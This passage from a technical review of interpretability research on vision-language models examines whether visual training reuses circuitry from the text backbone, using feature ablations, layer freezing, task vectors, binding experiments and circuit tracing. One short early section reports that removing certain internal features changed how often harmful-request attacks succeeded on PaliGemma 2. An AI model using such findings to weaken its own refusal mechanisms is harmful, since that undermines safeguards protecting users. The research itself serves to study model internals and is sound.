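| Printed text | 16.9 points less accurate | 36.8% |
| Unsafe content | 24.0 points fewer successful attacks | 21.8% |

The features for printed text depend most on the image, which makes them better candidates for something specific to vision. But nearly two thirds of their activation remained when there was no text to read. The change in their directions is also compatible with Huangfu and colleagues' finding that VLMs read printed words largely with the heads that copy text, since a head can perform the same function while the features it transmits change.

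In the safety experiment, an attack counted as successful if another VLM judged that PaliGemma 2 had complied with the harmful request. Removing the top features for six categories, such as self-harm and violence, lowered the success rate by 18 to 28 points each, compared with an average of 9.7 points across all 1,061 candidate features. Accuracy on general questions hardly changed.

The success rate can fall for reasons other than refusal. Removing some candidate features made the output collapse, and Batra and colleagues had to filter those features out afterwards. In other cases, the model may have stopped recognising the dangerous object. They did not compare the features with the refusal direction, which controls whether a text model declines a request.

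### Do the changed features matter more than the others?

Batra and colleagues tested in PaliGemma 2 whether selecting adapted features was necessary. They left out parts of the selection procedure and measured the effect of removing the features that the remaining steps selected.

| How they selected the features | Spatial accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
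| More active on spatial questions, and still active with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, and adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All three criteria | −12.3 | −0.1 |

When the procedure did not require features to be adapted, it returned features that the model needs for almost everything. The requirement clearly helps to exclude these, but this does not show that spatial reasoning depends mainly on adapted features. Some preserved features might also be specific to spatial relations, and MMDiff would never select them. A fairer comparison would match adapted and preserved features for how often they are active and how strongly they favour spatial questions, then remove each group separately.

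The last two rows are also hard to reconcile. Adding a criterion can only shorten the list of candidates, so the ten features behind the 12.3-point drop were also candidates in the row above, where the drop was only 1.0 points. The researchers must therefore have picked features from the list differently in the two rows. The 12.3-point drop is the average for the ten features ranked by their effect on accuracy, so that ranking may explain the larger drop more than the neutral prompts do.

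As a further control, Batra and colleagues trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from a random start. The ten features ranked highest for spatial questions were active on every test example, and removing them had no effect on average. Starting from the text backbone's SAE therefore helps in finding features in a VLM. The randomly started SAE had no earlier version to compare with, so this result is not evidence about which features visual training changed.

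### The same features before and after instruction tuning

The study's most direct evidence that adaptation builds new circuitry comes from two versions of PaliGemma 2, pt-448 and the later mix-448. Both can process images, but only mix-448 has been instruction-tuned. Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from both.

| Relation | Change in accuracy, pt-448 | Change in accuracy, mix-448 |
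|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 |
| Touching | −4.84 | −12.10 |
| Consists of | −2.86 | −11.43 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| Left or right of | −4.64 | −9.60 |
| In, inside or on | −2.09 | −8.63 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 |
| Across | −2.08 | −7.58 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 |
| Average | −3.16 | −12.34 |

On average, removing a feature hurt performance almost four times as much after instruction tuning, although "right side of" alone accounts for nearly a third of the increase. Batra and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2 acquired most of these spatial features through training on images rather than from its original language model.

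The test cannot support that conclusion, because neither version is the original language model. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers trained all the weights of the encoder, connector and backbone on 1 billion examples with images, then on another 50 million at higher resolution to produce pt-448. The tasks included detecting and outlining objects, which require a model to learn where things are.

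The comparison therefore covers only the last part of PaliGemma 2's visual training. It suggests that instruction tuning made the ten directions more important. It is still unknown whether the directions came from Gemma 2's text training or from the first billion examples.

Even the effect of instruction tuning is uncertain, because pt-448 may have been bad at the test to begin with. Hugging Face's *PaliGemma 2 Mix* (2025) explains that the pt versions are meant to be fine-tuned on a particular task before use. Guessing gets about half of true-or-false statements right, so a model that starts at 55 per cent can lose only about 5 points before it is guessing, while one that starts at 85 per cent can lose 35. Batra and colleagues report the changes in accuracy but not the starting scores.

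Another of their experiments may help explain those scores. They tried to improve the earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which had no instruction tuning, by adding directions taken from the tuned version, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.6 points over the ten relations. On "ahead of" it rose by 30.77 points, so it must have started at about 69 per cent or lower. The added directions might have activated spatial machinery that was already there, or merely corrected a tendency to answer "no" too often. In either case, some of the earlier version's low accuracy did not come from missing circuitry.

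The choice of directions also favours the later version. Batra and colleagues selected the ten directions for their effect in mix-448, and the same features might have slightly different directions in pt-448. If the cosine between a feature's two directions were 0.88, removing one would leave 47 per cent of the length of the other ($\sqrt{1 - 0.88^2} \approx 0.47$), perhaps enough for the model to keep using it. The test would be fairer if another ten features were selected for their effect in pt-448 and removed from both versions.

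The two reversals of sign may mean only that the features had little effect before instruction tuning, and they could still have existed then. Removing random features changed spatial accuracy by between −1.96 and +1.04 points, so the gain of 1.55 for "behind" is only just outside that range. The gain of 3.27 for "facing" is further outside it.

The "ahead of" feature appears to have been fully in use before instruction tuning. However, the figures for this relation are consistent with a set of only 39 statements, where 10.26 per cent is four answers, so a difference of one or two answers would have made the two versions look less alike.

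The appendices address neither the earlier visual training nor the weakness of pt-448. A good way to address the first would be to add a VLM whose backbone has never been trained on images. One candidate is Venhoff and colleagues' model, which connects an image encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B, the same backbone as this PaliGemma 2. If removing the direction for "right side of" from that model damaged its judgements about left and right, visual training would not have been needed to create the feature. If the removal did no damage, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model is weak at answering questions about images.

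### Groups of images that move together

A model's representations may change in a simpler way than a list of features that changed direction suggests. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaVA before and after fine-tuning on captions about places, colours or emotions. LLaVA had already been trained on images, so the results concern later specialisation, not the first step from text to vision.

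Researchers collected the model's internal vectors for images whose captions contained a given word, such as "bus", and sorted them into 20 groups of similar vectors. They treated the average of each group as a "concept" and used the logit lens to label it with words. After the model was fine-tuned on places, some concepts kept most of their words and gained a few about places, while others changed almost completely.

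Khayatan and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the new concepts from the old ones. For each old concept $u$, they averaged the movement of its images and added the result:

$$u_{\text{shifted}} = u + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{m \in A}(b_m - a_m)$$

Here $A$ is the group of images, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the vectors for image $m$ before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, the shifted concept shared more words with the matching concept in the fine-tuned model than the original concept did. The match was closer when the vectors in a group had moved in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.65 for fine-tuning on colours.

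This result is weaker than recovering new concepts from the old model alone. The old concept $u$ is the average of the vectors $a_m$, so adding the average movement gives exactly the average of the new vectors $b_m$. The calculation therefore already uses the fine-tuned model's vectors for those images. The match does show that images grouped together before fine-tuning tended to stay together afterwards, which fits gradual changes to existing concepts better than complete replacement.

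The concepts that changed completely may not be evidence of new circuitry, because the grouping method always returns 20 groups and small movements can change the boundaries between them. Repeating the grouping on the unchanged model from different random starts would show how many concepts appear or disappear without further training.

The amount of change also depends on how long training lasts. In a smaller experiment on images of dogs, Khayatan and colleagues found that concepts moved steadily further from their starting points during fine-tuning, though two concepts about hot dogs moved less than the others. Similar measurements during a VLM's first visual training, starting from the text backbone, could show whether its spatial features develop gradually from text features or appear without a recognisable predecessor.

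## Which layers visual training needs to change

Visual instruction tuning usually updates every layer of the backbone, but some of those updates may be unnecessary. Researchers can test this by training only some layers and comparing the result with a fully tuned model. If the partly tuned model performs nearly as well, the frozen layers needed no new circuitry for images.

Palacios and colleagues ran this test on two VLMs. To choose the layers, they first studied where these and several other VLMs process images.

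### Skipping layers for images and for text

Layer skipping copies the visual tokens' vectors from one layer to a later one, so the layers in between don't process them. It also stops text tokens from attending to visual tokens in those layers. Attention knockout only blocks this attention, by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, and the visual tokens still pass through every layer. If skipping some layers harms performance and knockout in the same layers does not, the visual tokens need processing there before the text tokens attend to them.

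When Palacios and colleagues skipped the first six layers for visual tokens, every model kept more than 90 per cent of its normal average performance on six benchmarks. Performance fell to the level of a model given no image only when they skipped about half the network. Skipping five layers at a time did the most harm around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 of 36 in OneVision-4B.

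On text-only benchmarks, by contrast, skipping a few early layers reduced performance almost to guessing. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble word fragments into words and phrases, a step that visual tokens do not need. This fits the finding that visual tokens, when they enter the backbone, already resemble its middle-layer representations of text. But the text test appears to be harsher, because it skips the layers for the whole prompt, whereas in the image test the question still passes through every layer. The two tests would be comparable if the text test skipped early layers for a written caption but not for the question about it.

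In OneVision-4B, skipping layers 6 to 12 did a lot of damage but knockout in those layers did almost none, so they must process the visual tokens themselves. In LLaVA-7B, both interventions did damage in the same layers, which suggests that the text tokens' access to the image matters more than any processing of the visual tokens.

*ViCA* (2026) supports this interpretation. It retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that no layer of the backbone updated the visual tokens, though text tokens could still attend to them. The model kept 98.8 per cent of its average performance across nine benchmarks. Nikankin and colleagues' results had made the image positions a likely place for new circuitry, but LLaVA-1.5, at least, can do without nearly all computation there.

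### An earlier result on information flow

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (*What's in the Image?*, 2024) had already found that the middle layers matter most in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They asked it to describe 80 photographs, blocked attention to the image in various layers, and used a language model to compare the objects in the new and original descriptions. Their F1 score falls when the new description omits or invents objects. In practice, the highest possible score was about 0.8, because the language model making the comparison did not always match objects correctly.

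When the text could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of 80, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. Kaduri and colleagues also blocked attention from the generated words to the image in every layer, and the score was still 0.4. The model could apparently draw on a summary of the image stored at the words "describe the image". When they instead blocked attention from those words to the image, the score was zero, and the model often output an apology for being unable to see images.

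These experiments show which layers a finished VLM uses to process an image, but visual training may not have changed those layers. A language model whose weights were left unchanged might also process images in its middle layers.

### Comparing neighbours before and after tuning

To measure what tuning changes, Palacios and colleagues gave each VLM the same question with a picture and with a caption in place of the picture. They recorded the vector at the prompt's last token in both cases and compared the two sets of vectors with a measure called information imbalance:

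$$\Delta_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts. For each picture prompt $i$, the researchers find the other picture prompt with the most similar vector. They then rank the caption prompts by their similarity to caption prompt $i$, and $r_i$ is the rank of that neighbour's caption prompt. With 1,000 prompts and an average rank of 5, the imbalance is 0.01. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about 500 and the imbalance is about 1. A low value means that neighbours among the pictures predict neighbours among the captions. Swapping the two sets gives the imbalance in the other direction, which can differ.

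After instruction tuning, pictures and captions predicted each other best in the middle layers, around 6 to 13 in LLaVA-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B and 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B. In later layers, especially in OneVision-4B, captions predicted pictures better than pictures predicted captions. Palacios and colleagues conclude that tuning aligns images with abstractions the backbone had already formed from text.

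A smaller measurement, on LLaVA-7B's visual tokens instead of the last token, is good evidence that some of this alignment needs no change to the backbone. Before tuning, the model consisted of its text backbone, Vicuna, and a trained connector. The average imbalance between visual tokens in late layers and caption tokens in middle layers was already 0.17, and tuning left it almost unchanged, at 0.19. For visual tokens in middle layers, tuning lowered the imbalance from 0.47 to 0.33. The untouched backbone could evidently bring images close to text, but only late in the network, and tuning made some of this happen earlier.

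### Training only some of the layers

Palacios and colleagues then repeated visual instruction tuning with part of the backbone frozen. In LLaVA-7B they trained only layers 6 to 16, and in a separate run only the other 21 layers. In OneVision-4B they compared training layers 8 to 25 with training the other 18. The table gives each model's scores as a percentage of its scores under full tuning, averaged over 20 benchmarks with images and six with text alone.

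| Layers trained | Image benchmarks | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, layers 6 to 16 | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| LLaVA-7B, all other layers | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| OneVision-4B, layers 8 to 25 | 100.4% | 100.0% |
| OneVision-4B, all other layers | 98.0% | 100.1% |

Training only the middle layers is clearly enough for these benchmarks, but it may not be necessary, since training everything except the middle layers also recovers most of the performance. If images required a new mechanism that only the middle layers could hold, freezing those layers should have lowered performance far more.

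The percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because the model can answer many questions without the image. In Palacios and colleagues' tests, the fully tuned LLaVA-7B keeps about half its performance when the image is removed. Of the performance that the image adds, the middle layers recover about 98 per cent and the other layers about 87 per cent.

Some of LLaVA-7B's loss may be unrelated to images, because training the outer layers also reduced its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a text test of everyday knowledge, from 60.5 to 41.9 per cent. The outer-layer runs also trained the tables that convert words to vectors and back, which the middle-layer runs left unchanged. But the middle layers' advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image (a rank correlation of about 0.5), so general damage probably does not explain all of it.

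OneVision-4B lost no text ability, and its middle layers' advantage was only 2.4 points. Its backbone may have had less to learn, because OneVision's standard recipe trains all the weights on 85 million image-text pairs before instruction tuning. If Palacios and colleagues started from the resulting model, as their list of checkpoints suggests, even the frozen layers had already received visual training. They also trained OneVision-4B's image encoder in both runs, and the connector in both models, so these parts could have compensated for the frozen layers.

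### Spreading the changes out

In *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about which layers to train. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, to tune different sets of layers in Bunny, a VLM built on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B.

| Layers tuned (numbered 0 to 31) | Average over ten benchmarks |
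|---|---|
| All 32 | 62.2 |
| Eight, spread evenly | 61.8 |
| 8 to 15 | 60.5 |
| 0 to 7 | 60.2 |
| 16 to 23 | 59.5 |
| 24 to 31 | 58.3 |
| Only 31 | 57.1 |

The figure for layers 24 to 31 is the average of the ten scores that Wang and colleagues list, which differs from the 57.26 they print.

Among the consecutive blocks, the one just before the middle did best, but eight layers spread through the network did better still. Small adjustments at many depths would explain this more easily than a new visual mechanism at one depth. Palacios and colleagues, who also trained blocks of eight layers, likewise found that the early-to-middle ones did best, but they did not test a spread-out set.

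The last row is the most informative about existing circuitry. Layer 31 is the final layer, so tuning it cannot change how the first 31 layers process an image. With only that layer tuned, Bunny still reached 92 per cent of its fully tuned score, although that percentage, too, includes questions that need no image. The loss was concentrated in a few skills. Accuracy on questions about printed text fell from 64.3 to 53.7 per cent, and the score for linking descriptions to particular objects fell from 50.1 to 38.5. On TDIUC, which mostly tests simple recognition and counting, accuracy fell by less than a point.

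Full tuning may only improve the input to the text-copying heads that Huangfu and colleagues identified, so the drop in reading does not necessarily mean that full tuning builds a new reading mechanism.

### With the backbone untouched

Palacios and colleagues did not compare the fully tuned model with one trained on the same data while its whole backbone stayed frozen. The gap between the two would set an upper limit on how much the changed weights could be contributing. They measured the geometry of the vectors in a LLaVA-7B model with a trained connector and an untouched backbone, but reported no benchmark scores for it.

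Wang and colleagues took the finished LLaVA and restored all its layers to their values in Vicuna. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it gives the right answer a higher probability, rose from 2.43 to 80.75 on questions about printed text. This increase exaggerates how much LLaVA needs the changed weights, because the connector had learned to work with the tuned backbone. Restoring any single block of eight layers slightly lowered perplexity on the same questions. So LLaVA needed some of its changes for this task, but no single block's changes were essential.

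Other comparisons on LLaVA-1.5 suffer from similar problems:

- *Explore How to Inject Beneficial Noise in MLLMs* (2025) describes a frozen language model as a significant constraint, which small LoRA additions relieve. But in the frozen version the connector was frozen too, after learning only from the first training stage.
- *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of 5.5 points in telling similar categories apart when the backbone trains in the first stage as well as the connector. LLaVA's usual second stage trains the backbone anyway, so this measures the value of starting earlier.

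*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports the strongest result with a frozen language model. Training only about 50 million adapter parameters for a text-only model with 743 billion produced scores of 71.4 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and 56.8 per cent on the harder MMMU-Pro. A second, unrelated frontier model gave nearly identical results. A language model with an adapter can therefore do well on difficult visual questions without any change to its own weights.

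It is less certain how much of that performance comes from seeing the images, because performance on MMMU also depends on knowledge. In Palacios and colleagues' tests, OneVision-4B scored 52.0 per cent on MMMU with the images and 43.2 per cent without them. On MMMU-Pro, which filters out questions that text alone can answer, it scored 34.3 per cent with the images and 23.0 per cent without them. A very large language model might also answer many of these questions without the images.

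Single-image perception stopped improving early as the frozen models grew. No model of any size could compare several images, a skill the training data did not cover. As with other failures of frozen models, the cause could be the backbone or the adapter. Tuning the same 743-billion-parameter model on the same data, with and without comparison examples, would help show which.

Freezing the language model seems to hurt performance more in other kinds of model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) studies models that turn text and images into vectors for search, and notes that a frozen text backbone seems to limit how well they understand inputs other than text. *Mellow* (2025) reports that a small audio model scored close to chance on reasoning tasks when its language model stayed frozen. Small backbones may have fewer suitable mechanisms to reuse, but no experiment cited here varies both the size of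 the backbone and whether it is tuned.

### Adding new parts for images

Some developers give the model new components for images instead of relying on the backbone's own layers. Flamingo (2022) adds cross-attention layers between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. In these layers, text tokens attend directly to the encoder's vectors, so the image never enters the sequence as visual tokens. A gate controls how much of the result is added to the residual stream.

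Llama-3.2-Vision-90B has a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary block. Its developers never updated the language weights during visual training, so any mechanism this training built must lie in the image encoder or the added layers. Palacios and colleagues switched off some of the cross-attention layers after training. The model scored 103.5 per cent of its original performance with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, and 39.5 per cent with only the other cross-attention layers active. This model, too, therefore takes in most of what it needs from the image in the middle of the network, even though its language weights are unchanged.

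The design's benefit is harder to judge. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B averaged 61.5 on the 20 image benchmarks, below the 71.6 of the much smaller InternVL2-8B, whose backbone had visual training. But the Llama model scored zero on one yes-or-no benchmark, probably because of how it formatted its answers, and the two models differ in many other ways.

Visual parameters can also go in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces an MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), each layer has 128 experts available to all tokens, plus one that processes every text token and one that processes every visual token. The split adds stored weights without adding computation per token. The finished model averaged 63.2 on 25 image benchmarks, close to the 63.8 of the similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but that comparison does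 not isolate the effect of the separate experts. *Youtu-VL 2.0* also mixed images with text throughout training instead of adapting a text backbone.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separate parameters more directly. They trained models from scratch on text and images, with either one shared MLP per layer or a separate MLP for each kind of token. Separate MLPs improved text prediction, image generation and answers to questions about images. These models had no earlier text training, so the benefit cannot come only from preserving old language abilities. But it could come partly from size, because the version with separate MLPs stored 2.3 billion parameters and the shared version 1.5 billion, although both used 1.5 billion per token.

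Sharing some experts between images and text may work better than separating them completely. *MoIIE* (2025) combines experts for images, experts for text and experts for both. Its lower layers mostly used the image experts for visual processing, and deeper layers relied increasingly on the shared ones. The shared experts did better than the separate ones on general benchmarks such as MMBench.

Experts can specialise in images even when developers do not assign them to images or text. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) identifies a cluster of 462 experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B that received at most 5 per cent of their activations from text tokens, and another of 433 that received 60 to 65 per cent from text. Unlike Youtu-VL 2.0, this model has a text-only predecessor, in which those 462 experts presumably did some work on text. If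 their weights have barely changed since then, the router is sending images to existing circuitry, but if the weights have changed a great deal, the experts are good candidates for repurposed or new circuitry.

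## Task vectors, object binding and traced computations on images

Training some layers of a VLM and freezing others shows where the model has to change, but not what the layers compute. For a few small tasks, researchers have traced the computation, which lets them check more closely whether the model processes images with circuitry from its text backbone.

### A task in a single vector

A language model given "Greece: Athens", "Italy: Rome" and then "France:" usually continues with "Paris". Partway through the network, the vector at the last colon encodes the task (naming a capital) rather than the answer. Patching this "task vector" into a run whose prompt has another country but no examples can make the model name that country's capital.

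Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task vector taken from text also works on an image. They used six tasks, such as naming a country's currency or the word for an animal's young. They gave a VLM five text examples of a task and saved the vector at the last colon. In a second run, they gave it only an image and patched the vector in at the same layer. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

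| Source of the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always giving the examples' most common answer) | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |
| Vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Vector from text examples in the text-only backbone | 37% | – | 52% |

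The vector from text did much better than putting the same text examples in the prompt, partly because the models tended to ignore the examples and caption the image. Its advantage over image examples is less certain. In Idefics2, that advantage comes entirely from one task, naming young animals, where the vector scored 62 per cent and image examples scored 12. Over the other five tasks, the vector averaged 48 per cent and image examples 49.

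The last row tests whether adaptation preserved the language model's use of task vectors. Vicuna and Mistral, the backbones of LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, were trained only on text, yet their task vectors worked at least as well in the VLMs as the VLMs' own. For the same examples, the backbone's and the VLM's vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 in Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The VLM's later layers can therefore still use task vectors produced by the text-only backbone.

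This is strong evidence that images and text share a later stage, and that this stage existed before visual training. It fits the finding that the query and answer parts of picture and text circuits are interchangeable, although Luo and colleagues did not identify the heads or neurons involved. It reveals little about how the model processes the image, because the vector supplies only the instruction to name a capital. The model still has to work out the country from the picture, possibly with circuitry that visual training built.

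### Why image examples teach less

Image examples can produce a task vector similar to the one from text examples, but it is often noisier. In Idefics2, the logit lens decoded the vector for the capitals task to "headquarters" in a middle layer, whether the examples were text or images. For the food flavour task, text examples gave "flavor" and "taste", while image examples gave "yes", "none" and "anger".

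Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, measured the effect of this weakness with an odd-one-out task. The odd one out differs in either colour or shape, and the models can learn which only from the examples. Without examples, they scored between 39 and 50 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.4 per cent with four text examples but 63.6 with four image examples, and Gemma-3-12B scored 91.4 and 72.9. The gap was smaller in the larger versions of both models.

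In the middle layers, each example's label attended to the object that justified it, even when the model then answered wrongly. But the prompt's last token hardly attended to the labels or those objects until the late layers, and by then the labels' attention to the objects had weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the models work out the rule but fail to apply it to the new image. A similar problem occurs with photographs of landmarks, where the model identifies the landmark too late to recall facts about it.

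Their interventions support this explanation only weakly. Spreading attention evenly over the image tokens cut accuracy to 50.6 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and to zero in Gemma-3-27B, but it probably also blurred the image the question was about. A more targeted intervention, which copied the labels' mid-layer attention pattern to the last token in later layers, raised accuracy on the odd-one-out task by at most 1.1 points, far too little to close the gap.

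### Which colour belongs to which object

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a model has to bind each colour to the right shape. Text models have the same problem with sentences, and Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found one solution in every sufficiently large model from two families, Pythia and LLaMA. The model adds a "binding ID", which works like a numbered tag, to the vectors of words that belong together:

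$$Z_k = f(x_k) + b(k)$$

Here $f(x_k)$ represents the content, such as "green", and $b(k)$ is the tag for the $k$-th object. To answer a question about the square, the model retrieves the colour whose tag matches the square's.

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, looked for such tags on image patches in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In their task, an image shows a green sphere and a red cube. The text states that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, and the model is asked what the sphere contains.

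They could not observe the tags directly, so they estimated the difference between two of them. They subtracted an object's vector in first place from its vector in second place and averaged over many examples, which should cancel the content and leave $b(2) - b(1)$. Adding this difference to the first object's patches and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags.

| Tags swapped | Correct on first object | Correct on second object |
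|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The objects' (in the image) | 0% | 5% |
| The items' (in the text) | 5% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 95% |
| The objects' or the items', using random vectors of the same length | 100% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because the objects and items matched again. The estimates came from different shapes, colours and letters, so the tags do not depend on the content.

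This is good evidence that VLMs bind images to text with the same kind of algorithm that text models use. It does not show that the tags on image patches are the same ones the backbone used for words, or that the same attention heads use them. The objects also appeared in fixed places, so their tags might simply have been their locations.

### Location as the tag

In Qwen2-VL-7B, the tag seems to be a location. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave the model a picture and a caption that left out one object, and asked it to describe that object. At the last token, the missing object's location became clear around layer 19, and its colour and shape only in later layers. Patching individual heads revealed that one group, mainly in layers 18 to 21, computes the location, and another, mainly in layers 21 to 27, uses it to fetch the object's features from its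 patches.

An attention head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at other positions to determine how much it attends to each. Assouel and colleagues shifted the keys of two objects' patches by the average difference between their locations, so that each had the other's location tag. Doing this in the layers with the fetching heads made the model give the wrong object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time. The same change in earlier layers had much less effect.

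Weak location tags also help explain mistakes. In a four-by-four grid, accuracy fell from 79 to 59 per cent when many objects shared colours and shapes. Replacing the last token's vector at layer 18 with the average vector for the same target location in the easier pictures raised accuracy to 70 per cent.

The VLM's algorithm looks similar to one in LLaMA-7B, where the heads that track objects in boxes also pass along an object's position. But Assouel and colleagues ran all their experiments on the VLM, so it remains open whether the same heads look things up by position in Qwen2-7B, its text backbone. Their patching method could answer this.

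Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* that most of the location information comes from the image encoder. They arranged three objects in a row and trained simple classifiers on visual tokens straight from the connector. The classifiers identified an object's place in the row almost perfectly, and they also worked on background patches in strips above and below each object. Swapping the left and right strips changed the model's answer, but swapping only the objects' own patches did not reliably change it.

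To test the backbone alone, the researchers removed this information by replacing each object's tokens with tokens from an image where it stood alone in the centre, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Swapping the objects' own tokens now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The backbone can therefore compute the order itself and store it in the objects' tokens, much as text models store it in word tokens.

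This backup is more likely than the main route to be inherited from text. In the main route, the backbone only needs to use the locations it receives, not compute them. The same location signal also matters in ordinary photographs, where strengthening it in every visual token corrected 54.5 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes about object locations, compared with 13.1 per cent for random directions.

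### Binding before and after visual training

Unlike these binding studies, *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) compares VLMs with their text backbones, using three generations of Qwen models and only text inputs. A model can look up a bound word by positional binding, for example by pairing the third name with the third city, or by symbolic binding, which matches the content of the words wherever they appear. The researchers patched between prompts for which the two strategies give different answers, and measured the strength of symbolic relative to positional binding.

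| Generation | Text model | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

Symbolic binding was already the stronger of the two binding mechanisms in every text model, so visual training did not have to build it. The VLMs relied on it more than the text models did, and they were better at finding facts in long texts. On one such task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0 per cent and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6. Images may not be the cause, because the further training of Qwen3-VL also included plain text and very long inputs, either of which could improve the same skill.

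To isolate the effect of images, Buzeta and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on a lookup task with at most eight objects. After training on text alone, it averaged 37.2 per cent on longer lists. Further training on images of the objects, then on a mixture of images and text, raised its score on longer text lists to 69.5 per cent. Without images, adding filler tokens to the text to vary the words' positions raised the score to only 57.5 per cent.

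In the last layer, the small model's binding changed from almost entirely positional to mostly symbolic, and it stayed mostly symbolic after text returned to the training data. This is closer to building new circuitry than anything in the Qwen comparison. But the model had learned from a single rigid text format, in which counting positions was enough. Ordinary text is much more varied, which probably explains why the Qwen backbones had developed symbolic binding without images.

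### Tracing a computation from feature to feature

Patching tests one step of a computation at a time. An attribution graph instead maps the many steps behind a single answer, with the help of transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and imitates the layer's output, using only a few features:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})\big) + b_{dec}$$

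TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has one direction that activates it and another that it writes to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much it contributes to features in later layers.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP layers in Gemma-3-4B. For a given prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed, which makes the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ a simple product:

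$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "planet" feature has an activation $a_s$ of 3 and its connection to a "Mars" feature has a weight $w_{s \to t}$ of 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to the Mars feature's input. People then inspected the features and grouped similar ones by hand. Because attention stays fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended to a particular patch, which was the decisive step in the binding experiments.

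For a picture of Mars, the graph leads from general visual features for planets to a feature that represents both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars", and from there to the answer. Features for space shuttles were also active, although the picture contained no shuttle. For a hand with six fingers, the graph leads from visual features of a hand directly to the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six.

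Features that combine images and text appeared from about layer 20 onward, except for some numeral features in lower layers. This is compatible with the earlier test on the same model, in which synthesised pictures showed alignment from layer one, because that test did not require any single feature to respond to both images and text.

To test the Mars graph, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those from a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This shows that the visual features can control the later ones, at least when transcoders replace the model's MLPs. They judged the effects by inspection and did not report a success rate.

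The combined features are evidence that images and text share components in Gemma's later layers. Because Gemma 3 has no text-only predecessor, they can't show whether vision-language adaptation preserved existing components. Applying the same tracing to Qwen3-VL could show whether its feature for Mars was already present in Qwen3.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, also traced Gemma-3-4B, but tested their graphs by removing parts of the image instead of steering features. They used the transcoders to find the ten most important patches for a word in a caption. In their examples, removing these patches lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with an SAE.

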